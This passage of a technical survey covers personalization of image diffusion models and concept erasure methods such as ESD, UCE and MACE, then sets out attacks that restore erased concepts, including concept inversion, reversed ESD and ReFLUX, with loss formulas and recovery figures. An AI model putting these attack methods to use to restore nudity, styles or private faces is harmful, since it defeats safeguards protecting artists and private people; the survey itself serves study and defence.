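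People often use LoRA and DreamBooth together because LoRA specifies how to store the change and DreamBooth specifies what to train on. *Diffu-LoRA* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with three kinds of adapter, all trained with the same two DreamBooth losses. It proposes adapters whose rank varies between layers. On 12 of the DreamBooth subjects, these adapters followed prompts best for every subject and had the best overall balance of likeness and prompt-following, although other methods did slightly better on a few individual scores. The method's developers ran the test themselves, but it does separate the effect of the adapter's design from that of the loss.

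### Using a photograph without training

Textual inversion, DreamBooth and LoRA all need new training for each subject. With encoder-based methods, a developer instead trains a component once to convert photographs into a form the denoiser can use, and afterwards a user only has to supply a picture.

Ye and colleagues' IP-Adapter does this with a second set of cross-attention layers. CLIP's image encoder turns the reference photograph into a single vector, and a small network expands it into four vectors of the same length as those for words. Each cross-attention layer of the frozen U-Net gets a partner with its own key and value matrices, and the software adds the two results:

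$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) + \mu\,\text{Attention}(Q, K', V')$$

$K$ and $V$ come from the prompt as usual, while $K'$ and $V'$ come from the photograph. Both parts use the same queries $Q$, so every position in the image can draw on both the text and the photograph. The user sets $\mu$ to control how much the photograph influences the result, and setting $\mu = 0$ restores the original model. Earlier adapters fed image vectors through the layers meant for text, which lost much of the detail.

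The new parts have 22 million weights. Ye and colleagues trained them on about 10 million captioned images, which takes far more work than one DreamBooth run but doesn't have to be repeated for each subject. The adapter also worked, without retraining, on three models that other people had fine-tuned from the same base. In 2023, Ye and colleagues acknowledged that it could imitate a picture's content and style but couldn't keep a subject as consistent as textual inversion or DreamBooth could. Compressing a photograph into four vectors probably explains part of this, since a version that used finer image features gave more consistent results. That version also tended to copy the photograph's layout, which made the images less varied.

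Later methods changed the encoder. According to *DLADiff* (Jia, Miao and colleagues, 2025), some portrait systems use a face-recognition network because such networks already distinguish one person from another. In recent image-editing models, the generator itself has learned to carry a subject over into a new picture when given a photograph and a written instruction. The boundary between editing a photograph and personalizing a model was clearer when editing techniques mostly kept the original image's structure.

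### How the methods compare

DreamBench, Ruiz and colleagues' test set, allows a rough comparison. It contains 30 subjects, such as backpacks, stuffed animals, dogs and cats, with 25 prompts for each. Likeness in the table below is the DINO score. Prompt match is the similarity between CLIP's representations of the image and the prompt.

| Method | Pictures needed | Training time per subject | Stored per subject | Likeness | Prompt match |
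|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 3–5 | About 2 hours (2022) | About 3 kilobytes | 0.569 | 0.255 |
| DreamBooth, all weights | 3–5 | About 5 minutes (2022) | About 1.7 gigabytes | 0.668 | 0.305 |
| DreamBooth with LoRA | 3–5 | No comparable figure | About 1% of each changed matrix in the example above | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| IP-Adapter | 1 | None | Only the photograph | Below DreamBooth, according to Ye and colleagues | No comparable figure |
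| Six reference-image models tested in 2026 | 1 | None | Only the photograph | 0.684–0.754 | 0.298–0.320 |

The scores for textual inversion and DreamBooth come from the same experiment on Stable Diffusion. People who saw the images side by side also preferred DreamBooth, judging its likeness better in 68% of comparisons (against 22% for textual inversion) and its match to the prompt better in 81% (against 12%). Ruiz and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, using the textual inversion settings that Gal and colleagues had published for an earlier model. Better settings might have narrowed the gap, though probably not closed it.

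The last row comes from Zheng and colleagues, who tested the reference-image models in 2026. All six scored above DreamBooth's 0.668 on likeness and about the same as DreamBooth on prompt match. A user can now get, without any training, a likeness that needed fine-tuning four years earlier, at least for objects and pets. The scores don't show that using a reference image works better than fine-tuning, because several of the newer systems run on much stronger base models than the Stable Diffusion of 2022, and DreamBooth would presumably improve on those too.

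Zheng and colleagues also refined three of the models by training a small adapter for about three seconds to reproduce a single picture exactly. The refined models kept finer details of subjects they had never seen, and the best score rose to 0.800. In Ruiz and colleagues' test, real photographs of the same subject scored 0.774 against one another. A generated image can hardly resemble the subject more than real photographs do, so a higher score may partly reward copying the pose or viewpoint of the reference. But the prompt scores fell by only 0.001 or 0.002, so the refined models were still placing the subjects in new scenes.

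According to *Decomposing Subject-Driven Image Generation via Intermediate Structural Prediction* (2026), DreamBooth, textual inversion and IP-Adapter all capture a subject's overall appearance better than its fine details. The lettering on a mug may be blurred, for example. Whether this matters for a face depends on whether viewers still recognise the person, which can't be determined from a score measured on backpacks and dogs.

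### Defences that assume fine-tuning

Immunization trains a model before release so that later fine-tuning on chosen concepts works badly. An attacker may not need to fine-tune, however, if the model accepts reference photographs at run time or someone has made an adapter that lets it do so. A private person could then still be exposed even if the developer had prevented every DreamBooth run on the released model.

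An IP-Adapter trained on one model can work on related models, so one trained on an ordinary model might also work on an immunized version of it. Ye and colleagues didn't test this, and immunization might change the weights enough to break the adapter. A claim that an immunized model resists personalization therefore needs to be tested with reference images as well as fine-tuning.

Protective changes to photographs have a similar gap. Jia and colleagues found in 2025 that most of these defences covered only fine-tuning. To defeat fine-tuning, the altered photograph has to disrupt a training process that keeps changing the model's weights. A reference-image method leaves the weights fixed, so the photograph has to distort the encoder's output instead, and the person protecting the photograph doesn't know which encoder an attacker will choose. One unprotected photograph is also enough for such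 a method.

Defences against fine-tuning still have some value. Fine-tuning can use several pictures of a subject, and it works on models that cannot take a photograph as input. People also use it to make small adapters that others download, so preventing it on a widely used model could keep many people from using the same adapter.

### Why the procedure can't reveal the purpose

The DreamBooth loss depends only on pictures, captions and noise. It has no term for who is in the pictures, whether that person agreed, or what the user will ask for afterwards. A parent who wants a family portrait in the style of an old oil painting therefore minimises the same loss as someone who intends to humiliate a stranger. In both cases the weight changes encode a face, so a defence that stopped the model from learning new faces would also prevent the parent from making the portrait.

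Gal and colleagues warned that a user could copy an artist's style by training on their pictures without consent, instead of paying for the work. They also suggested that artists might use the method to license their own style. Both uses could involve the same illustrations and produce the same word vector, differing only in whether the artist had given permission.

Personalization is useful because it can show the subject in scenes that nobody photographed, but this also makes it dangerous. The training pictures can be ordinary whatever the user plans to do with the result, so checking them would miss much of the misuse.

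In 2022, Gal and colleagues recognised that personalization could produce more convincing fake images of private individuals, but thought their own method did not preserve identity well enough for this to be a concern. In 2025, Jia and colleagues described nearly identical synthetic identities made from a few photographs or even one.

Personalization and relearning can use the same training procedure. Liu and Zhang point out that applying the DreamBooth loss to an erased model can bring back the concept that the developer removed. To separate acceptable uses from harmful ones, a defence needs information from outside the training procedure, such as which concept the developer wants to block, whose photographs are being used, or what the generated images show. Once the weights are public, the developer can't check the photographs or the generated images, so it has to decide before release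 which concepts the model should resist learning.

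## How concept erasure changes a model's weights

To erase a concept, the developer changes the original model's weights $\theta_0$ into new weights $\theta$ without repeating the original training. Methods differ in which weights they change and in what the erased model generates instead of the concept.

### ESD steers the prediction away

Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), needs only the concept's name and no images. Its starting point is a formula that makes a picture $x$ less probable the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept $c$:

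$$P_{\theta}(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta_0}(x)}{P_{\theta_0}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The number $\eta$ sets how strong the penalty is. Since predicted noise stands in for the gradient of the log-probability, Bayes' rule turns this formula into a target for the noise prediction:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

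The first term is the original model's prediction for an empty prompt, which leads to some ordinary picture. The bracket is what the concept's name adds to the prediction, the same difference that classifier-free guidance amplifies. Here it has a minus sign, so the target lies on the opposite side of the empty-prompt prediction. The loss, which *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes out in full, is the squared distance to that target:

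$$L_{\text{ESD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\text{target}}\rVert^2\right]$$

Training uses two copies of the model, the frozen original and a copy being trained. The copy being trained generates a partly denoised picture for the prompt "Van Gogh". The original then predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The training target combines the two predictions.

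Suppose the original model predicts 0.2 for one number in the latent without a prompt and 0.5 for "Van Gogh". With $\eta = 1$, the target is $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$. At a guidance strength of $\beta = 5$, the original model uses $0.2 + 5 \times 0.3 = 1.7$. If training reaches the target and does not change the empty-prompt prediction, the erased model uses $0.2 + 5 \times (-0.3) = -1.3$. So guidance, which normally strengthens a style, now pushes the picture further away from it.

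Which weights are trained matters as much as the loss. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters. ESD-u trains the other layers, which help form a car even when the prompt doesn't contain the word "car". When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-u also removed traces of it from pictures in other artists' styles, while ESD-x had little effect unless the prompt named him. They therefore recommend ESD-x for artists' styles and ESD-u for content that can appear unprompted.

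ESD trains only on prompts that contain the target concept's name. *CRCE* (2025) criticises it for ignoring related concepts, both those that should disappear with the target and those that should stay.

### UCE rewrites the cross-attention matrices

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates new weight matrices directly, in less than a minute, instead of training the model gradually (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*). It edits $W_K$ and $W_V$, which turn word vectors into the keys and values that the denoiser uses.

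The developer lists the concepts to erase, $E$, and the concepts to preserve, $P$, and picks a more general replacement $c_i^*$ for each erased concept $c_i$. "Van Gogh" might become "art". With $W_0$ as the original matrix, UCE finds the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i \in E}\lVert W c_i - W_0 c_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P}\lVert W c_j - W_0 c_j\rVert^2$$

The first sum makes the new matrix respond to "Van Gogh" as the old one responded to "art". The second keeps its response to every preserved word as it was. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, so it has an exact solution. Writing $M$ for the sum of $c\,c^{\top}$ over all the words in both lists, the solution for a single erased concept $c$ rearranges to

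$$W = W_0 + W_0\,(c^* - c)\;c^{\top}M^{-1}$$

For any input $x$, the edited matrix therefore adds to the old response the "art" response minus the "Van Gogh" response, multiplied by $c^{\top}M^{-1}x$. This multiplier measures how much $x$ resembles "Van Gogh" after discounting what the listed words have in common. If it is zero, the response doesn't change. Each matrix changes along one input direction per erased concept, and the layers that turn keys and values into brushstrokes don't change.

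Gandikota and colleagues tested how many artists UCE could erase from a set of 1,000 while preserving the rest. FID, which measures how much a set of generated pictures differs statistically from real ones (lower is better), rose from 14.49 for the original model to only 15.09 after 100 erasures, but reached 72.40 after 500. The pictures also matched their prompts much less closely after 500 erasures. The edits all change the same matrices, so they interfere with each other, and the second sum can only limit this interference.

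Later methods make the edit smaller. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes LOCOEDIT, which edits only the layers and attention heads that matter most for the concept. *Empty SPACE* (2026) repeats the closed-form calculation until it produces a sparse matrix, in which many entries are zero.

### MACE also treats the neighbouring words

A text encoder mixes information between words, so in "a photo of a puppy" the vectors for the other tokens also carry some information about the puppy. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the end-of-prompt marker, and the model still drew a puppy. An edit that changes only the response to the target word can therefore leave enough information in the other vectors to produce the concept.

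MACE, short for mass concept erasure, starts with a closed-form edit to the keys and values of the words surrounding the concept. To erase "airplane", it gives the other words in "a photo of an airplane" the keys and values they would have in "a photo of the sky". This step does not change the response to "airplane" itself.

A LoRA adapter then deals with the target word. The original model draws eight pictures of the concept, and a segmentation program marks where the object is in each. Training lowers the attention that those regions pay to the word:

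$$\min \sum_{i,\,l} \lVert A^{i}_{t,l} \odot m \rVert^2$$

Here $A^{i}_{t,l}$ is the attention map for token $i$ of the concept's name at layer $l$ and step $t$, $m$ is the mask that marks the object, and $\odot$ multiplies them position by position. Training concentrates on the less noisy steps, when a portrait is already taking on a particular person's features. In the noisiest steps the model is still forming a general face, and changing how it handles those steps would also degrade images of other people who share the target's first name.

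MACE trains a separate adapter for each erased concept. Averaging the adapters weakens them all, so MACE solves another least-squares problem to find a single matrix that reproduces each adapter's output for that adapter's words while preserving the model's other responses. The released model contains only the merged matrices, so a user can't unload the adapters.

Lu and colleagues erased up to 100 concepts in this way, but each one required separate training. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* notes that the procedure depends on diffusion's denoising steps, so it doesn't apply to autoregressive image models, which generate a picture piece by piece.

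### Gradient ascent, SalUn and Scissorhands

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower its noise-prediction error. Gradient ascent adjusts them to raise that error on pictures of the unwanted concept. The process has no natural stopping point, since a squared error can grow without limit. Yuan and colleagues report that researchers use gradient ascent less for diffusion models than for language models because it damages the pictures the model generates.

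In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) saw this damage when they tried to erase airplanes from a small model that draws ten kinds of object. Gradient ascent and fine-tuning on airplane pictures with random labels both also spoiled the cars and birds. Fine-tuning on everything except airplanes did not erase the airplanes.

Saliency unlearning (SalUn) trains only the weights that matter most for the concept. It computes how strongly each weight affects the loss on the unwanted images, freezes those with little effect, and fine-tunes the rest with mismatched labels. In a text-to-image model, this means training the model's prediction for a Van Gogh picture labelled "Van Gogh" to match its prediction for the same picture with a different label.

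Wu and Harandi (2024), in *Scissorhands*, object that a model may still memorise the unwanted pictures while learning to attach the wrong labels to them. Their method, Scissorhands (SHS in some comparisons), begins by destroying the influential weights instead of retraining them. It scores weight $\theta_j$ by

$$s_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_j}\,\theta_j\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the unwanted images. The product estimates how much the loss would change if someone set that weight to zero. Scissorhands replaces the highest-scoring weights with random numbers, which also harms other concepts, so it then repairs the model by minimising

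$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

The minus sign is gradient ascent again, and $\lambda$ controls its strength. Repair could easily restore the erased concept, since a Van Gogh landscape has much in common with other landscapes. Before each step, Scissorhands therefore compares the gradient $g$ of this combined loss with the gradient $g_f$ of the loss on the unwanted images. If their inner product is positive, following $g$ would also improve the model's predictions for those images. The software then removes the overlap:

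$$g' = g - \frac{g^{\top}g_f}{\lVert g_f\rVert^2}\,g_f$$

To a first approximation, a step along $g'$ leaves the loss on the unwanted images unchanged. This guarantee applies only to the developer's own training steps, so it no longer holds when someone else continues training with the ordinary loss.

### A forgetting term and a retention term

Yuan and colleagues reduce most methods that fine-tune a model to one pattern:

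$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + b\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The retention term is usually the ordinary noise-prediction loss on images the model should still be able to generate, and $b$ is its weight. The forgetting term is either the negative of the ordinary loss on unwanted images, as in gradient ascent, or the distance between the model's predictions for the unwanted concept and for something harmless. UCE has the same two parts but applies them to keys and values instead of images.

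| Method | Forgetting term | Retention term |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | Moves the prediction for the concept's name to the opposite side of the empty-prompt prediction | None |
| UCE | Gives the concept's words the keys and values of a more general word | Preserves the keys and values of listed words |
| MACE | Replaces traces of the concept in neighbouring words and lowers attention to its name | Preserves the keys and values of words from general captions |
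| SalUn | Trains influential weights to give the prediction for a different label | Preserves noise predictions on retained images |
| Scissorhands | Resets influential weights, then raises the error on unwanted images | Preserves noise predictions on retained images |

Erasure training starts from the original weights, which already do well on the retained images, so any large move away from them tends to increase the retention loss. According to Yuan and colleagues, this is why the erased model's weights stay close to the original's. Most retention terms have this effect only indirectly, since they compare outputs and would permit very different weights that produced the same images. ESD has no retention term, but it also starts from the original weights and makes a limited number of small changes. The developer wants the weights to stay close because this preserves the rest of the model,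 but it also means an attacker needs only a small change to return to the original weights.

A retention term protects only the concepts the developer included. In *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show examples in which SalUn erased Van Gogh's style while retaining 20 kinds of object. SalUn still degraded other styles, such as ink art, and everyday scenes, such as a kitchen.

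Their own method, MiM-MU, drops the retention term and uses the original model to judge how much of the concept is in a picture. The measure at step $t$ is

$$I_t(x, c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,t,\varnothing)\rVert^2$$

where $x_t$ is a noisy version of a picture $x$ that the erased model generated. If the name "Van Gogh" barely changes the original model's prediction, the picture contains little that the model associates with him. Minimising this directly would require computing gradients through two networks, so Cheng and colleagues instead train the erased model towards the distribution of pictures that the original generates without a prompt. ESD's target describes the same distribution when $\eta = 0$. They report good erasure with less damage to other content on a benchmark of 50 styles and 20 objects.

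### Erasure in flow-matching models

Most of these methods were developed when Stable Diffusion 1.4 was the standard test model. ESD's original code is incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, which uses flow matching, but *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) overstates the problem when it calls ESD itself fundamentally incompatible. A flow-matching model's velocity $v$ gives the noise as $z_s + (1-s)v$, and the weights on the two predictions in ESD's target, $1+\eta$ and $-\eta$, add up to one. Replacing every noise prediction in the target with a velocity prediction therefore describes the same target and changes only how the loss weights the steps. The choice of layers is harder to carry over, because a transformer such as FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers like those ESD-x trains.

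*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 22 earlier methods and reports published tests or official code on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX for only six of them, including ESD and UCE, both on FLUX.

The erasure method CeFlune works on both U-Nets and transformers because it selects among linear layers, which both contain. It runs the original model with a prompt that describes the concept and again with an empty prompt, recording each layer's output throughout generation. It compares the two sets of outputs to find the layers that respond to the concept, and trains only those. One loss steers the model's overall prediction away from the concept while limiting damage to other images. Another trains the selected layers to respond to the concept's prompt as they did to the empty prompt in the original model.

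Li and colleagues compared CeFlune with 15 other erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 11 on Stable Diffusion 3. CeFlune had the lowest average attack success rate under five attacks. All five attacks change the model's inputs but not its weights, so the result is little evidence of whether CeFlune withstands further training. *FlowErase-RL* instead treats erasure in flow-matching models as optimising a reward.

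### What these methods promise

Li and colleagues define the erasure rate, a common way to score success, as

$$\text{ER}(\theta) = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[s_c\big(G_\theta(z_T, q_c)\big)\right]$$

$G_\theta(z_T,q_c)$ is the picture that the model generates from starting noise $z_T$ and a prompt $q_c$ for the concept. The detector $s_c$ returns 1 if it finds the concept in the picture and 0 if it doesn't. Lu and colleagues want erasure to cover synonyms as well, and they want prompts about unrelated things to give the same results as before. These requirements all concern prompts. Put formally, the developer chooses a set of prompts $Q$ and aims for

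$$\Pr_{z_T}\left[s_c\big(G_\theta(z_T,q)\big)=1\right] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } q \in Q$$

with $\delta$ close to zero. This is suppression for the prompts in $Q$, and it places no limit on other prompts, on starting noise that someone has chosen deliberately, or on what the model draws after a small change to $\theta$.

The condition is weak because a developer could meet it without changing the model's weights. If $Q$ contains only prompts that name Van Gogh, one line of code that replaces "Van Gogh" with "art" in every prompt is enough, and the model can still paint in his style as well as ever. UCE makes nearly the same substitution inside the cross-attention matrices, and the rest of the network can still draw whatever it could before. Pham and colleagues used this remaining ability when they learned word vectors for erased models.

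Cheng and colleagues set a stricter goal, that the erased model never generates a picture containing the concept, whatever the prompt. This closes the gap in $Q$ but still considers only a model with fixed weights. For the model to have lost the ability to generate the concept, models with nearby weights would also have to be unable to generate it.

Enough training can teach a model almost anything, so erasure can't be expected to prevent relearning entirely. A reasonable standard is that restoring the concept should take as much data and computation as teaching it to a comparable model that never learned it. Fan and colleagues treat such a model, retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, as the gold standard for erasure. None of the losses above accounts for how much data and computation relearning takes, so a low loss is no evidence that relearning is hard.

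The early claims for erasure went well beyond the formal result. Gandikota and colleagues wrote that ESD "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", but they had not shown that this held against further training. *Unstable Unlearning* later showed that unrelated fine-tuning undid much of ESD's effect.

### Leaving the concept out of the training data

The alternative to erasure is filtering the training data, which takes far more computation. Gandikota and colleagues put the training of Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data at 150,000 GPU-hours. A developer who learns of an unwanted concept after training would need a similar amount of computation to retrain the model, whereas erasing the concept with UCE takes less than a minute. *Ablating Concepts in Text to Image Diffusion Models* (2023) similarly argues that retraining a model each time someone asks for their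 work to be removed would be impractical.

Filtering is also imperfect. On a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, a nudity detector flagged 796 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. The filter may have missed some images, the model may have combined things it learned from permitted ones, and the detector may have made mistakes. We can't tell from these figures how much each contributed, and few people can afford to train the same model with and without a filter to compare. The side effects of filtering are hard to predict too. The UCE paper cites research in which removing one kind of undesired content exposed another, or removing toxic content introduced new biases.

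Whether a model can rebuild a missing concept from its parts probably depends on the concept. A model trained on images of horses and horns but no unicorns might well draw a unicorn if the prompt describes one. It would have much more trouble with a particular stranger's face, because no ordinary description contains enough detail. After Fan and colleagues retrained a small model without airplanes, it drew unrelated images for the label "airplane" and still drew the other classes well. This is some direct evidence that a label can lose its meaning. But that model accepts only ten fixed labels, so the test couldn't show whether a model that accepts full sentences could assemble an airplane from a description of its parts.

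Someone can still teach a filtered model the concept later. If the model never learned a painter's style, for example, the new images must supply everything distinctive about it, whereas an erased model may still hold most of that information.

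## Restoring an erased concept on purpose

Researchers have restored erased concepts by changing as little as a single word vector and as much as every weight in the denoising network. They usually generate pictures of the concept before and after the attack and count how many a classifier recognises. Erasure methods leave different amounts of a concept behind, so it helps to convert these counts into a recovered fraction:

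$$\text{recovered fraction} = \frac{\text{score after attack} - \text{erased score}}{\text{original score} - \text{erased score}}$$

A value of 0 means the attack had no effect, and 1 means the concept appears as often as it did before erasure. The value can exceed 1 if the attacked model produces the concept more often than the original did.

### A new word for the erased concept

Concept inversion, which Pham and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies textual inversion to the erased model. It learns a vector for an invented word, $S_*$, from a few pictures of the concept, without changing any of the model's weights. To restore an erased artist's style, for example, the attacker then writes "a painting in the style of $S_*$". Developers at the time mostly tested erasure with the concept's name and similar wordings, so their tests didn't cover a vector that matches no dictionary word.

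Pham and colleagues tested their attack on seven erasure methods, all they knew of for Stable Diffusion up to September 2023. ESD, UCE, Ablating Concepts, Forget-Me-Not and Selective Amnesia change the model's weights. Ablating Concepts trains the model to draw a similar or broader concept when given the erased name. Forget-Me-Not lowers the attention to the name. Selective Amnesia trains the model to produce substitute pictures for the name while keeping other important weights near their old values. The other two methods, Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion, change only the guidance formula during generation.

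Ordinary textual inversion failed against these last two. Negative Prompt replaces the empty-prompt prediction in the guidance formula with the prediction for the unwanted concept $c$, so guidance pushes the picture away from $c$. Pham and colleagues therefore trained the vector to make this altered formula give the same result as ordinary guidance towards $c$. Leaving out $z_t$ and $t$, and writing $c_v$ for the prompt with the invented word, a perfect vector would satisfy

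$$\epsilon(c) + \beta\left[\epsilon(c_v) - \epsilon(c)\right] = \epsilon(\varnothing) + \beta\left[\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\right]$$

which rearranges to

$$\epsilon(c_v) - \epsilon(\varnothing) = \left(2 - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\right)\left[\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\right]$$

The invented word has to shift the prediction in the same direction as the concept's name does, but almost twice as far, to offset the push in the opposite direction.

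The table gives average results for ten kinds of object, including churches, parachutes and golf balls. A classifier recognised the right object in 77.9% of the original model's pictures.

| Erasure method | What it changes | After erasure | After concept inversion | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Weights | 0.2% | 60.1% | 0.77 |
| UCE | Weights | 2.9% | 59.4% | 0.75 |
| Ablating Concepts | Weights | 0.04% | 45.5% | 0.58 |
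| Forget-Me-Not | Weights | 3.9% | 44.6% | 0.55 |
| Selective Amnesia | Weights | 10.6% | 40.3% | 0.44 |
| Negative Prompt | Guidance | 28.6% | 76.2% | 0.97 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium setting | Guidance | 23.0% | 79.5% | 1.03 |

Mean accuracy across all seven methods rose from 9.9% to 57.9%. The conference version of the paper gives a larger rise, from 13.68% to 68.8%, but those figures average only the four methods in its main text.

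For painters' styles, 50 people rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that a picture had the same style as five real examples. Pictures from the erased models averaged 1.31. Concept inversion raised the average to 3.85, higher than for the original model's pictures, probably because the attack fits the learned word to real pictures by the artist, which gives it an advantage over the artist's name. In the nudity test, a detector's average count rose from 26.21 after erasure to 170.93 after the attack, compared with 99.75 for the original model.

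Some of the low scores in the table are less impressive because the methods also degraded or changed other aspects of the images. Concept inversion recovered almost no chain saws, churches or English springers (a breed of dog) from models edited with Forget-Me-Not, but Pham and colleagues found that these models also drew unrelated things badly. Selective Amnesia resisted the attack on nudity, with the count rising only from 2.5 to 5, but the model had also become worse at other concepts. Safe Latent Diffusion at its strongest setting was the hardest method to circumvent, but it can entirely change what a picture shows. It also offers little protection for a released model, because a user can generate pictures without the altered formula.

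The attack changes no weights, so if it produces a picture of the concept, the released network could still draw it, and the developer had blocked only some of the inputs that lead to it. Alternatively, the new vector might itself supply a concept the network had lost. To test this, Pham and colleagues trained two small models on handwritten digits, one with every digit and one with a digit left out. Textual inversion worked much worse for the missing digit. It also worked worse in Stable Diffusion 1.4 for concepts that were probably rare or absent in the training data.

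The learned vectors also work in the original model. A vector learned on a model with Van Gogh's style erased makes the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 generate images in his style, so it doesn't depend only on a quirk of the edited weights. Pham and colleagues conclude that erasure acts as a kind of input filter. A stronger method would lower the overall probability $P(x)$ of any picture $x$ that shows the concept, but nobody can compute $P(x)$ directly for a model of this size, so a developer can't simply train the model to lower it.

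### DreamBooth, and ESD in reverse

Pham and colleagues had ruled out fine-tuning as too easy. In May 2025, Liu and Zhang tried it on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the same ten objects. They erased the objects with ESD and, separately, UCE, then attacked the resulting models in two ways.

The first attack is ordinary DreamBooth, with a few pictures of the erased object as the subject. The second reverses ESD. Where ESD subtracts the contribution of the concept's name from the empty-prompt prediction, the reversed version adds it to the prediction for a broader concept $c^*$:

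$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c^*) + \gamma\left[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

For "a photo of a church", the broader concept might be "a photo of a building". The number $\gamma$ sets the strength, and fine-tuning moves the erased model's prediction for $c$ towards this target.

Liu and Zhang's notation suggests that the target comes from the original model, $\theta_0$, and it would have to for the attack to work against ESD. In the earlier example, the original model predicted 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 for "Van Gogh", while ESD trained the erased model to predict −0.1 for "Van Gogh". The bracketed difference is therefore +0.3 in the original model but −0.3 in the erased one, so a target computed from the erased model would lead further away from the style.

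The results below are mean classifier accuracies over the ten objects, with the recovered fraction in brackets.

| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After DreamBooth | After reversed ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.88% | 0.48% | 46.98% (0.63) | 76.68% (1.02) |
| UCE | 74.88% | 11.24% | 58.25% (0.74) | 48.80% (0.59) |

(The text of the paper gives 59.03% for reversed ESD on UCE, but the scores for the individual objects average 48.80%.)

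Reversed ESD undid ESD's erasure. The score for French horns fell from 99.75% to zero after erasure and rose to 100% after the attack, and no object ended more than about three points below its original score. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the attack trains on nearly the same loss as the erasure, with the sign changed. On UCE, the results varied between objects. French horns recovered to 99.25%, but tench, a freshwater fish, recovered to only 4.50%, compared with 68% originally.

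Liu and Zhang attribute the weaker recovery to how little UCE changes. This explanation is hard to follow, because a smaller edit should be easier to reverse. They also say they kept both attacks simple and did not try to maximise recovery, so the two erasure methods might rank differently under a better-tuned attack.

DreamBooth's results were uneven too. On UCE-erased models, it raised the classifier's recognition rate for chain saws to 98.50%, well above the original 77.25%. But it lowered the rate for golf balls, which UCE had barely erased, from 68.50% to 15.00%. Apparently, training on a few pictures can also make a model worse at drawing an object that the classifier recognises.

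Concept inversion, which doesn't change any weights, did better than DreamBooth on ESD-erased objects, reaching 60.1% in Pham and colleagues' test. The comparison is rough because the two groups made their erased models separately. Still, an attacker who can change more of the model doesn't automatically recover more of the concept. DreamBooth's prior-preservation term may have limited its recovery of the concept, because that term trains the model to keep drawing the general category as it did before.

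On one consumer graphics card, the DreamBooth attack took about 245 seconds and the reversed ESD attack about 369 seconds, averaged over three runs. Liu and Zhang measured these times on the cassette player, an object that the classifier recognised in only 6.75% of the original model's pictures. The times therefore measure how long a training run takes, but not how soon a recognisable object returns.

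They also restored five painters' styles, this time using CLIP to measure how closely each picture matched a description of the style. ESD reduced the average match from 0.219 to 0.093, and reversed ESD brought it back to 0.217. DreamBooth averaged 0.666 and scored 0.971 for Caravaggio. The DreamBooth figures are suspiciously high, since good personalization methods score only about 0.3 on a similar measure of how well a picture matches its prompt.

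### An attack built for FLUX

Those experiments all used Stable Diffusion. In *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that existing attacks worked poorly on FLUX and built one for it, called ReFLUX. FLUX joins the text and image tokens and calculates attention over all of them together, instead of using separate cross-attention layers. Each prompt token still has its own column in the attention matrix, and the erasure methods the paper examined on FLUX all worked by lowering the values in the columns for the concept's name.

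The natural way to undo this is to train those columns back up. When Jiang and colleagues did only that, the attention values grew out of control and ruined the pictures. ReFLUX therefore adds two terms that keep them stable:

$$L_{\text{attn}} = -\sum_{i \in C} A_i + \lambda_1 \lVert A \rVert^2 - \lambda_2\, H\big(\text{softmax}(A)\big)$$

Here $A$ is the attention matrix, $A_i$ is the column for token $i$, and $C$ lists the tokens that name the concept. The first term raises attention to the name, and the second keeps the values from growing too large. $H$ is the entropy, which is high when attention is spread widely, so the third term penalizes concentrating attention on a few tokens.

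ReFLUX combines this with two further losses. One adapts reversed ESD to velocity predictions, and the other keeps the rest of the picture close to what the model would otherwise have generated. For example, if the developer has erased "red", the attack should restore the colour in a prompt for a red car beside a lake without otherwise changing the car or the lake. The attack produces an adapter of only 3.57 megabytes.

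Jiang and colleagues also explain why some prompt attacks carry over badly from Stable Diffusion to FLUX. One such attack compares the encodings of prompts with and without the concept and adds the average difference to a new prompt. In CLIP's vocabulary, the words closest to that difference were related to the concept they tested. In the vocabulary of T5, the text encoder FLUX relies on, the closest words included "matter" and "leader". Jiang and colleagues attribute this to T5 representing whole sentences more than individual words. Searching for a single prompt on FLUX could also take more than 20 minutes.

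### Training towards the original model's prediction

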